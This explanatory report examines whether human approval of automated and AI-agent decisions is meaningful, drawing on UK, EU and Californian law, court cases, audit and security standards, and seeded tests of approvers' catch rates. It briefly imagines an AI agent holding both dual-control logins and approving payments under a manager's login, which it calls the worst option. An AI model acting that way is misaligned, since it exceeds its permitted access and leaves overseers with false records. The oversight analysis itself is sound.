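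The draft also gives an example that passes. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This passes because a person made the decision, even though the software started the process.

An approval step that has never changed an outcome can probably still meet the first criterion, although the words "actual impact on the outcome" seem to exclude it. The HR example doesn't depend on how often the manager decides against a warning, and ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) describes a review after a decision as one "with the possibility that you could change it". A recruiter who reads every file and is free to disagree can therefore be meaningfully involved even after agreeing 500 times in a row.

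The organisation would still need evidence of a real review. The ICO advises it to keep a record of how the person was involved, which a log of names, times and approvals doesn't provide. A useful record might list the documents the recruiter opened and give a short reason for the decision, though people can write reasons without much thought.

None of the criteria concerns the share of bad recommendations the reviewer catches. A trained recruiter who reads each file but usually defers to the software would probably meet them, even if a test showed that the recruiter missed most bad recommendations. The guidance therefore does more to rule out approvals given without reading the file than approvals that fail to catch errors.

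The guidance isn't final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final version was due that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice should follow, probably not before 2027. It will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. Until then, the five criteria are the regulator's interpretation, and a court could disagree.

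### Employers who believed a person was deciding

The ICO published a review of automated recruitment on the same day as the draft, after speaking to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Many described their tools as supporting human decisions, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog. But the ICO's evidence suggested that people were often not meaningfully involved, and that the tools were making decisions with serious effects on candidates.

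Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's main finding, which is that many such employers are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". The word "likely" matters because the ICO was describing a pattern, not ruling that particular employers had broken the law. Employers took part voluntarily, and those with worse practices may have been less willing to talk to a regulator, so the review can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is.

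The finding casts doubt on surveys in which organisations classify their own systems. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It suggests the figure is low because many systems labelled "decision support" retain some human involvement. If employers often use that label for tools that decide on their own, some of those systems should be counted as automated.

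The impact assessment also cites a survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These answers don't show what the checkers look at or whether they could change a decision. A company that wants to know its legal position should follow some cases through the workflow instead of asking the department whether it has a human in the loop.

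### GDPR Article 22 and the token review

The EU's main data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law under which court decisions assessing human behaviour could not rest on automated processing alone.

If any human step meant that a decision was no longer "solely" automated, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click a button. A group of EU data-protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token review. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the group's successor endorsed them in 2018.

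The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that banks use to decide on loans. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's step counted as the decision, the agency could avoid the rules on automated decisions, and the bank might be unable to explain how the score was calculated.

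So having a person approve the last step doesn't necessarily make the whole decision human. The German court that referred the case had noted that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was low. A long record of agreement could help an applicant argue that the approver relied heavily on the software, even though it is weak evidence of the approver's catch rate. The organisation could answer with evidence that someone assessed the cases individually. But *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle how much reliance is too much when the software and the approver belong to the same company.

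### Two reviewers at Uber

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court examined Uber's review process in a case about four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software first flagged possible fraud and that, according to Uber, two members of its risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output.

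For three of the drivers, the court still found that the decision was exclusively automated. Uber hadn't explained how the employees had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) summarises the court's finding that the human reviews were only "a symbolic act".

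The fourth driver lost this part of the case because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. An employee can listen to a driver and still follow the software, so an interview doesn't prove an open mind. But it can bring out facts that the software doesn't have, and it leaves evidence that somebody spent time on the case.

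Uber's two reviewers may well have read the files, but the court didn't have to decide whether they had, because Uber had failed to show what difference they made. An organisation that expects to rely on its approvers in court therefore needs records from the time of the decision, since a protocol doesn't show what reviewers did in a particular case.

The court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. In October 2023, a lower court imposed €584,000 in penalties on Uber for failing to comply, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, a drivers' union that helped bring the case.

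In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", so the fine was not a penalty for token approvals and does not show how much review is enough.

Uber disputes both the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). By October, Uber had appealed and no court had given a final ruling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*).

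### Will the EU change Article 22?

The European Commission proposed amendments to Article 22 in November 2025. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which regulators read as a prohibition with exceptions. The proposal would instead list when organisations may make such decisions. One existing exception covers decisions necessary for a contract, but companies have been unsure whether automation can be "necessary" if an employee could do the same work. Under the proposal, the exception could still apply in that case.

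This would make it easier to automate some decisions openly, but it wouldn't turn token approvals into human decisions, because the Commission kept the word "solely". The proposal is still some way from becoming law, so for now organisations have to follow the existing article. Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

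### California's definition

California's privacy rules define human involvement more precisely. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as credit, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when the business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

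To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision. They must also review and analyse the output with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A loan officer who knows how to interpret the score and may overrule it, but never looks at it, fails the second requirement. The duties for businesses that use such technology begin on 1 January 2027.

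This definition leaves less room than the British one for arguing that an employee was involved in a general sense. It still doesn't specify how long the analysis should take or how often the employee should disagree.

### Make the review real or treat the decision as automated

The legal effect of a token approval depends first on whether the workflow makes a significant decision about a person. Refusing someone a loan clearly does, but paying a supplier usually doesn't, especially if the supplier is a company. The finance manager's 4,000 approvals therefore mostly fall outside these rules.

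If the decision is significant, the organisation must check whether somebody meaningfully reviews each case. If nobody does, the decision counts as automated whether or not the approval step is kept. The organisation can then either introduce meaningful review or meet the conditions for automated decisions, which differ between the three places.

| Place | When an organisation may automate a significant decision | What it must offer |
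|---|---|---|
| UK | Generally, with tighter limits if it uses sensitive data such as health records | An explanation of the decision, a chance to respond, human intervention on request and a way to contest the result |
| EU | If the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents, with tighter limits for sensitive data | For contracts and consent, at least human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the result |
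| California | Generally, if it meets the duties in the next column | Notice in advance, access to information about the decision and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

An organisation in the EU may therefore have no legal ground for automating the decision, and would then have to make the review real or stop deciding this way. It must also give people meaningful information about the logic involved. According to Rijo, the Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company can't refuse simply because they are a trade secret, but has to put that claim before an authority or court. In California, a business can in many cases replace the right to opt out with an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

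In the UK, the ICO distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which comes afterwards when someone asks for it. The reviewer needs real authority and access to the facts in both cases, so an organisation that moves its token approval to the appeals stage would still break the rules. It can't use spot checks there either, because the affected person has the right to start the review. The organisation normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex.

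A hypothetical lender's agent assesses 20,000 loan applications a year, and a loan officer confirms each recommendation within a few seconds. Reviewing every application properly, at six minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, about a year's full-time work for one person. If the lender instead treated the decisions as automated and 1% of applicants asked for a review, 200 reviews of 45 minutes each would take 150 hours. The lender would also have to pay for explaining the decisions and handling the requests.

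The second option can protect applicants better than the existing approvals, with far fewer reviews. Applicants who ask for a review can supply missing information, such as proof that a debt belonged to somebody else. Bad decisions should also be more common among contested cases than among all 20,000, and reviewers tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often these reviews change the outcome, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

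However, an applicant who doesn't understand the explanation or has no time to complain gets no review. If the people most likely to suffer from errors are also the least likely to contest them, the lender has a good reason to pay for individual reviews even where the law allows automated decisions.

Individual review isn't practical for some decisions. In a Dutch collective action, a foundation alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating rides, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. A court may find that these decisions aren't significant enough for Article 22 to cover, or that an exception applies. But if Article 22 does apply, adding an approval button wouldn't help Uber comply, because no employee could consider every ride before offering it to a driver.

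Keeping the token approval and telling applicants that a person decided is the worst choice under these laws, because the lender pays staff to click "approve" but must still provide the safeguards, and applicants don't learn that they can ask for a real review. A lender that isn't sure whether its reviews are good enough could keep them and offer the safeguards too. In the EU, it would still need a legal ground in case a court decided the reviews didn't count. If the system is high-risk, the AI Act's separate oversight duties will also apply once they take effect.

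### Who answers for a token approval?

Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, explains that data-protection law places responsibility mainly on the business using an agent, rather than the company that built it. He quotes Richard Nevinson, an ICO director, who said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". By the same logic, a lender can't avoid responsibility by blaming the loan officer who clicked "approve".

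Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the EU's AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a deployer from giving one caseworker 300 files a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing the right decision, and many decisions have no agreed right answer.

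Workload can be easier to prove than bias. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the report, a computer system flagged claims where the diagnosis wasn't on the list approved for the procedure, and doctors then signed off the denials in batches.

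Cigna rejected this account. It said the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and doesn't use AI, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews happen after treatment. Patients can still receive bills they expected their insurer to pay.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that its health plans promised that a doctor would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and that signing denials in batches broke this promise. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, so the ruling didn't establish how Cigna's doctors had reviewed cases.

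The American "robo-signing" scandal produced clearer outcomes. In many states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and its employee swears in an affidavit that the facts about the debt are correct. In 2010, it emerged that employees at several mortgage companies were signing thousands of these affidavits without checking the facts. One employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. In a working month of 160 hours, he would have had less than a minute for each, even if he did nothing else.

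In 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. They also agreed to new standards requiring people who sign affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts, based on a review of the records. The settlement resolved the allegations without a trial. It also covered many other complaints about how the companies had treated borrowers, so the $25 billion isn't a measure of what the unread affidavits cost.

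Most of the affidavits may have been right about the debt. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and reported in 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, although a small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead. That didn't excuse the signatures, because the courts relied on a sworn statement that someone had checked. If signing an approval means that a review took place, the approval can be false even when the underlying decision is correct.

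One case did end in a criminal conviction. In 2013, a federal court sentenced the former president of DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents, to five years in prison. She had pleaded guilty over a scheme she organised, which involved more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents. Her employees had signed other people's names on her instructions, so this was forgery and not just careless approval.

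### Does the approver protect the public or the system?

The person nearest to the failure often takes the blame instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

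One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but a light on the control panel had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. An approver who sees a green tick for "supplier verified" could be in a similar position if the tick means only that the software ran the check.

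The usual reply is that removing the named approver doesn't make anyone else accept responsibility. If a payment or a rejection passes through several companies' software and no person has to approve it, each company can blame another. Rijo says Article 22 exists to keep a human answerable for decisions that change lives. A named person can also refuse, ask questions or complain to a superior, whereas a general policy that "the organisation is responsible" gives no particular person a reason to.

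A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 lends some support to both sides. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. American accident investigators identified her inattention as the immediate cause and also criticised Uber for inadequate safety management, including supervising its drivers poorly and failing to address the complacency that automation can cause. The driver neglected a real duty, but Uber had designed the job in a way that made this predictable.

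Elish's argument is therefore a reason to give approvers more control, or to also hold responsible the people who design their work, rather than to remove the approver. The loan officer can fairly be held responsible for ignoring an application that they had six minutes to read. But if the lender allows one hour a day for 80 applications, the officer has 45 seconds for each, and the manager who set that schedule should be responsible for the unread ones.

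## When do contracts and audits hold the step in place?

No statute requires the finance manager to approve each of the company's 4,000 payments, but the company may have promised the approval to somebody. Its agreement with the bank might require two people to release a payment, its auditor might test the manager's review every year, and a large customer's contract might mention it. The company can renegotiate these promises, unlike a statute. Until it does, dropping the approval can be expensive even if the approval has never stopped a bad payment.

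### A company that declined two-person approval

Choice Escrow and Land Title, a Missouri company, held buyers' money during property sales and wired it to the sellers at closing. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered dual control, in which one employee enters a payment online and a second employee, using a separate login, approves it before it reaches the bank. Choice declined and signed a waiver accepting the risk. In November 2009, Choice forwarded a warning about online fraud to the bank, which recommended dual control again. Choice's director of business development replied that one of his colleagues was often alone in the office, so it would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

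The following March, a thief used a virus to capture an employee's login and imitate the employee's computer, then sent $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. Choice sued BancorpSouth for the money and lost. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014), a federal appeals court held that Choice had to bear the loss. The court also revived the bank's claim against Choice for legal fees.

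### The rule on agreed security procedures

The case depended on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business wire transfers that American states have adopted. Under Article 4A, the bank normally bears the loss when it carries out a payment the customer didn't authorise. The bank can pass the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure. The bank must also prove that it accepted the payment in good faith and followed the procedure and the customer's written instructions.

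A bank can also rely on a procedure that the customer turned down, if it was commercially reasonable and the customer agreed in writing to be bound by payments that pass a different one. Wollman acknowledged that by 2010 passwords and a check on the user's computer may not have been enough to stop fraud. But BancorpSouth had also offered dual control, and although nobody had used it, the offer helped the court find the bank's procedures reasonable as a whole.

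Courts judge what is reasonable by the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Choice argued that it had too few staff for dual control. The court replied that one employee could enter a payment in the morning and another approve it in the afternoon, and that Choice could have authorised more employees.

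Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have checked each payment for anything odd. The stolen payment carried the note "invoice:equipment", although an escrow company has little use for equipment. The court held that Article 4A doesn't require a person to review every payment, and noted that the bank made tens of thousands of transfers for about 400,000 accounts. The law therefore didn't require a human approver at either company, but Choice lost $440,000 because it had refused to have one.

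An agreed procedure doesn't always protect the bank. Two years earlier, in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank*, another federal appeals court agreed with the customer that the bank's procedures were unreasonable. The bank's software had flagged the fraudulent payments as high-risk, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or warned the customer.

A company deciding whether to drop dual control can learn little from the fact that the second employee has never refused a payment, because much of the protection comes from the second login. A thief who has stolen one login can't release a payment alone. Wollman added that the thief's attempt would leave a pending payment that nobody at the company had created, which would alert the company. That only works if somebody notices the payment, and a manager who approves sixteen payments in a minute would probably approve the thief's as well.

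A company can also defeat dual control without formally removing it. If it gives its AI agent both logins so that payments go out faster, it has done what Choice's director joked about, and a thief who gains control of the agent can send payments without any other login. The bank could still show that it had followed the agreed procedure, so the company would probably bear the loss.

### How auditors test an approval

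Auditors of many companies listed in the United States give an opinion each year on the controls behind the accounts as well as on the accounts. Under AS 2201, the PCAOB standard for these audits, the auditor considers a control's design and operation separately. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would meet its objective when a competent person with the necessary authority performed it as prescribed. It has *operating effectiveness* if such a person actually performs it that way.

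Suppose the manager's approval is meant to catch altered bank details. If the payment card doesn't show the account number from the supplier register, even a careful manager can't compare it with the one on the payment, and the design is deficient. If the card shows both numbers but the manager never looks at them, the design may be fine but the operation is deficient. The company would fix the first problem by changing the card and the second by changing the manager's workload, training or habits.

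The PCAOB lists four ways to test a control, from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Auditors can ask people about it, watch them perform it, inspect the documents it produces, or perform it again themselves. To test the manager's approval, an auditor might choose 25 payments, look for evidence that the manager compared each with its invoice, and repeat the comparison.

A log of approvals is weak evidence in such a test. The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) warned auditors that checking for a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review works. The warning concerned reviews in which managers compare results with budgets or forecasts, but the reasoning also applies to payment approvals, because a click doesn't show what the manager compared. The alert is guidance from the regulator's staff, not a binding rule.

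Under AS 2201, an auditor can't infer that a control is effective just because other tests found no errors in the accounts. Even if all 4,000 of the finance manager's approvals were for correct payments, the auditor would still have to test the approval step directly before relying on it.

An approval step can leave good evidence even if the manager never refuses a request. For example, the manager might ask the purchasing department about an unfamiliar supplier, receive a delivery note in reply and attach it before approving. An auditor can then see from the exchange what prompted the question and how the manager resolved it.

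None of the four methods involves sending the manager a bad payment to see what happens, which limits what they can show when bad requests are rare. An auditor who repeats the comparison for 25 correct payments learns that they were correct, and may learn from the documents that the manager opened the invoices. To learn how many altered bank details the manager would miss, the auditor would have to test the catch rate directly.

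### Which controls are "key"?

Auditors need to test only the controls that are important to their conclusion about whether the company has adequately addressed the risk of errors in the accounts. These are known as key controls. Whether the manager's approval is key depends on the company's other controls. If the software matches every invoice to an order and a delivery record, and someone independent compares the bank statement with the accounts each month, the auditor may be able to skip testing the approval. If the approval is the only check that the company owed the money, it is probably key.

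If losing a key control creates a reasonable possibility that a material error will go undetected, the company has a *material weakness*, and the auditor must issue a public adverse opinion on its controls.

An approval that isn't a key control may still be worth keeping, because the wrong payments it stops can cost far more than the reviews, even when they are too small to matter to readers of the accounts. Conversely, an approval that saves the company no money may be the auditor's only evidence for a large part of the spending. The finance department therefore needs to assess an approval's savings separately from its value as audit evidence.

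### When the approver relies on an agent

COSO, a group of five American accounting and finance associations, publishes the framework that companies most often use to evaluate their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to language models and agents. It recommends human checking in proportion to the risk and treats a model's output as a claim that needs evidence.

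The publication distinguishes approvals that rely on AI from those that don't. If software matches accounting entries to supporting documents and a manager approves them using only the software's output, the company relies on the AI. It then needs the same standard of evidence for the AI as for any other financial control, including a record of the prompt, settings and model version. If the manager repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries and documents the result, the company doesn't rely on the AI in this sense and can keep less evidence about the software.

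The company still has to test the agent even if a human approves each payment. If the finance manager approves payments because the screen shows a green tick, the company is relying on the agent's check and has to test that check. The company could have the manager repeat some of the agent's checks, or it could test the agent properly and reconsider what the approval is for.

COSO also gives an example in which most transactions need no human approval. An agent posts a reconciliation automatically when its confidence in the match is above a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company checks a sample of entries afterwards.

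That example doesn't guarantee that a particular company's auditor will accept such a design. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) advises readers not to treat the publication as a "prescriptive rulebook". It recommends matching the amount of review and approval to the risk of each use, and agreeing early with auditors on what will count as evidence. It also suggests monitoring how often people override the software, to help detect changes in the model's performance. An override rate of zero is hard to interpret, for the same reasons as a log without refusals.

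KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) gives more weight to approval points, partly because agents can merge duties that companies used to divide. Suppose one agent enters a new supplier, a second matches its invoice and a third prepares the payment. If the agents share a model, the same flaw can affect all three even though their roles look separate, and the manager may be the only independent check left. KPMG therefore advises companies to look for conflicts between duties before they deploy such a workflow.

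A company may also need to keep an approval because a supplier's controls depend on it. Companies that process financial data for others often provide a SOC 1 report, in which an independent accountant assesses their controls. These reports usually list controls that the customer has to perform for the supplier's controls to work. KPMG expects companies to depend more on these customer controls, performed by people, as suppliers build AI into their software. If a payroll provider's report lists a manager's approval of each payroll file as a customer control, a customer that drops the approval can no longer rely on that part of the report.

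### Do SOC 2 and the payment-card standard name a human approver?

Software companies often make a similar promise about changes to their systems. Their customers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses controls over matters such as security. The criterion for changes, which Kirkpatrick (2019) quotes in *SOC 2 Academy*, requires "the entity" to authorise, test, approve and implement them to meet its objectives. It doesn't specify an approver or require a person to approve each change.

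The AICPA, the accountants' institute that publishes the criteria, supplements them with "points of focus", which describe features a good control may have. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the points revised in 2022 include separating duties so that nobody approves or tests their own work. But Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they materially meet the criteria. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) says that applying the criteria requires judgement.

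The requirement for a human approver usually comes from the company's own description of its system, which is included in the SOC 2 report. The US Department of Labor (2022) published a statement that lists separate criteria for judging the description and the controls. If the company writes that "a second engineer approves every release", the auditor will look for a second engineer. If it writes that every release must pass automated tests, and that a person approves changes to those tests, the auditor will examine that process instead and judge whether it meets the criterion. A company may therefore believe that SOC 2 requires a step that the company itself chose several years ago.

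It is less clear whether one agent may approve another agent's code. The criterion's wording doesn't rule it out, but two agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors, so an auditor could reasonably doubt that the second check is independent.

The payment-card standard, PCI DSS, binds businesses that handle card data mainly through their contracts with banks and card companies. Requirement 6.5.1 in version 4.0.1, published in 2024, says changes to live systems need "documented change approval by authorized parties", along with a description of the change, its security impact, testing and a way to reverse it. The standard lets the business decide who is authorised.

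The same standard also requires that when a business manually reviews its own software's code before release, someone other than the author does the review and management approves the result. This rule doesn't apply if the business uses automated code review instead, although 6.5.1 still does. Some businesses can also meet a requirement's stated objective by other means under a "customized approach", which involves a documented risk analysis and testing by an assessor. Businesses that assess themselves by questionnaire can't use that option.

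### How to retire a documented approval

Suppose a listed company wants to give its agent general authorisation to pay matched invoices under $10,000 without the manager's approval. It should work through the following steps in order, because each one can change the next.

1. Find every document that promises the approval. Signed contracts aren't enough. In *Choice Escrow*, the court treated a device check as part of the agreement although no written contract mentioned it by name, partly because the bank had posted a manual for it online. The company should also search its control list, payment policy, answers to customers' security questionnaires, and the reports of suppliers that assume it approves payments.

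2. Identify the control objective behind each promise. The bank may want to know that a payment order really comes from the company, while the auditor wants evidence that the company owed the money. A customer whose funds the company handles may want to be sure that no single person can move them. Matching invoices to orders might satisfy the auditor without helping the bank at all.

3. Show that a compensating control meets each objective. The company could run the automatic match for three months while the manager still approves every payment, then investigate each disagreement. It should also test the match with altered invoices, since real ones may contain few errors. For the bank's purposes, it might add a daily limit and a second login that the agent can't use.

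4. Agree the change with whoever relies on the approval. The bank and the customer may have to sign an amendment. The company should read any waiver closely, because the bank may be asking it to accept losses that the bank would otherwise bear. An external auditor has to stay independent and can't make the decision for management, but can explain what evidence the new control will need.

5. Amend the description. The control list, the payment policy and any published system description should all give the new procedure and the date on which it starts. Someone should also correct the standard answers that the sales team sends to customers.

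6. Switch the approval off on that date, and keep the old records. An auditor who relies on the approval in auditing the accounts needs evidence that it worked for the whole period of reliance, which may include months before the change.

Timing also matters because the auditor's opinion on controls applies to a particular date, usually the end of the financial year. A company that switches controls in the last week of the year may leave the auditor unable to rely on either the old control or the new one.

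Changing the contracts may cost more than it saves. If the manager's reviews cost $8,000 a year and the company would have to renegotiate 40 customer contracts to stop them, it might reasonably keep the approval until the contracts come up for renewal. It could leave the promise of a review out of new contracts in the meantime. A small supplier's largest customer may also refuse to change the clause.

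### If the promise outlives the step

A company that skips these steps can end up worse off than one that never offered the approval. Suppose a bank has agreed to call a customer before sending any payment above $100,000, but stops calling because customers have confirmed every payment for years. A thief then sends an order for $300,000. The bank can't prove that it followed the agreed procedure, so under Article 4A it will normally bear the loss. If the bank and the customer had agreed to replace the call with another commercially reasonable procedure, and the bank had followed it, the customer might have borne the loss instead.

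A software company might let its agents release code without human approval from March onwards, but leave the promise of a second engineer's approval in its SOC 2 description. When the auditor samples releases in the autumn, those made since March lack that approval. The auditor reports the exceptions, and may qualify the opinion if they are serious enough. Customers whose contracts include the same promise may have a claim for breach, though they might struggle to show any loss if the software worked. The company never told anyone that it was relying on automated tests instead, even though the tests may have been better than the second engineer.

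The worst option is to keep the log complete by letting the agent click "Approve" under the manager's login. The record then names a person who made no decision, and auditors and customers may rely on it. It also hides which actions the agent took, so a company investigating a wrong payment can't tell from the log whether the manager or the agent approved it. KPMG warns that even openly shared accounts weaken the audit trail when agents use them.

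## How can an organisation test whether the step makes a difference?

To learn whether the finance manager's approval makes a difference, the company has to measure how many payment requests are bad and how many of those the manager stops. The log doesn't record either number. The quickest method is to read the log more closely, which takes an afternoon. The slowest is to drop the approval for some payments at random and compare the results, which can take years.

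### What the log can still show

The log records when the manager approved each payment. Sixteen approvals in one minute leave less than four seconds for each, and nobody can open and read an invoice that fast. A long interval between request and approval is much weaker evidence of how the manager reviewed the payment, because the request may have waited for forty minutes while the manager was at lunch. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time between the submission of an agent's code and the review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, although reviewers were approving more and commenting less. Yu and colleagues think the code mostly sat in a queue. A company that wants to use times as evidence should therefore record when the approver opens the request and each attached document.

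Corrections and questions are better evidence of attention, if the log records them. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points made about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose approval rate hardly changed commented about as much as before. A manager who approves more and asks less is worth a closer look, though better requests would produce the same pattern.

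The log becomes more informative if two managers share the work and the software assigns each payment to one of them at random. If one manager refuses twelve payments in a year and the other refuses none, they are almost certainly applying different standards. If they were equally strict, the chance that all twelve refusals would come from the first would be about one in 4,000. Somebody then has to check the twelve refused payments. If nine were bad, the second manager probably approved about nine like them. The assignment has to be random because if each manager handled their own suppliers, one might refuse fewer payments just from having more reliable suppliers.

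Yu and colleagues also suggest flagging long runs of approvals by one person so that somebody else can inspect them. This is a sensible way to choose requests for a second look, but it doesn't reliably show whether the approver is doing the job well, because a long run may contain no bad requests. If one request in 1,000 is bad, even a perfect approver has about a 61% chance of approving the next 500 in a row.

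### Seeded requests

A company can measure the catch rate directly by mixing test requests in with the real ones. Someone outside the manager's team copies a genuine invoice, changes the bank account, and submits it the same way the agent submits its requests. The payment software has a list of these tests and won't send them to the bank, even if the manager approves them. Afterwards, the manager learns that the request was a test and what was wrong with it. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers used the same precaution.

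If the manager catches 4 of 30 seeded bad requests, the estimated catch rate is 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 31%. Catching 40 of 300 would give the same estimate with an interval of about 10% to 18%, but 300 tests a year would be a lot for someone who handles 4,000 payments.

Thirty tests are still often enough to tell a careful reader from someone who approves almost everything. A manager who caught 27 of them would have an interval of about 73% to 98% for their catch rate. But thirty tests are too few to measure small improvements. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 13% to 25% after redesigning the payment card, the company would need about 160 tests with each design.

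Seeding also affects the share of bad requests the manager catches, which is what it is meant to measure. If the manager normally receives four bad requests a year, adding 30 tests makes bad requests about eight times as common. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the manager may catch a larger share during the test than before it. The company would probably have to continue the tests to keep that improvement.

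If a step is never triggered, a single test can show whether it would work when needed. For example, if company rules send payments above one million to the finance director, the organisation can submit a test request for 1.2 million and check whether it reaches the director. It can also submit two requests for 600,000 each, to the same supplier on the same day, to see whether someone could avoid the rule by splitting a payment.

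### What airports have learned from testing screeners

Airports use seeded cases to test the people who inspect baggage. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the method is also meant to show screeners threats more often and give them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

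At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners then rated a sample of 600 threat images, they judged about a third unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and others showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of images with a bag.

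Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the researchers think the 88% probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They trust the scores more for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do well in a separate certification test. A company could likewise use seeded invoices to compare two payment cards or two approvers, even if it doubts the exact catch rate.

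Covert tests, in which a tester carries a prohibited item through the checkpoint, can give a much worse result. According to Good Morning America, ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams had got weapons or explosives past American screeners in 95% of attempts. The implied catch rate of 5% can't be compared with the 88%, because a covert test covers the whole checkpoint. A committee of the U.S. House of Representatives heard that, after further tests that September, the responsible inspector general listed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error. The equivalent for payments would be to email a false invoice to the company and see whether the agent, the matching software and the manager all let it through. This would show whether the company would pay a criminal, but not how much the manager contributes to preventing it.

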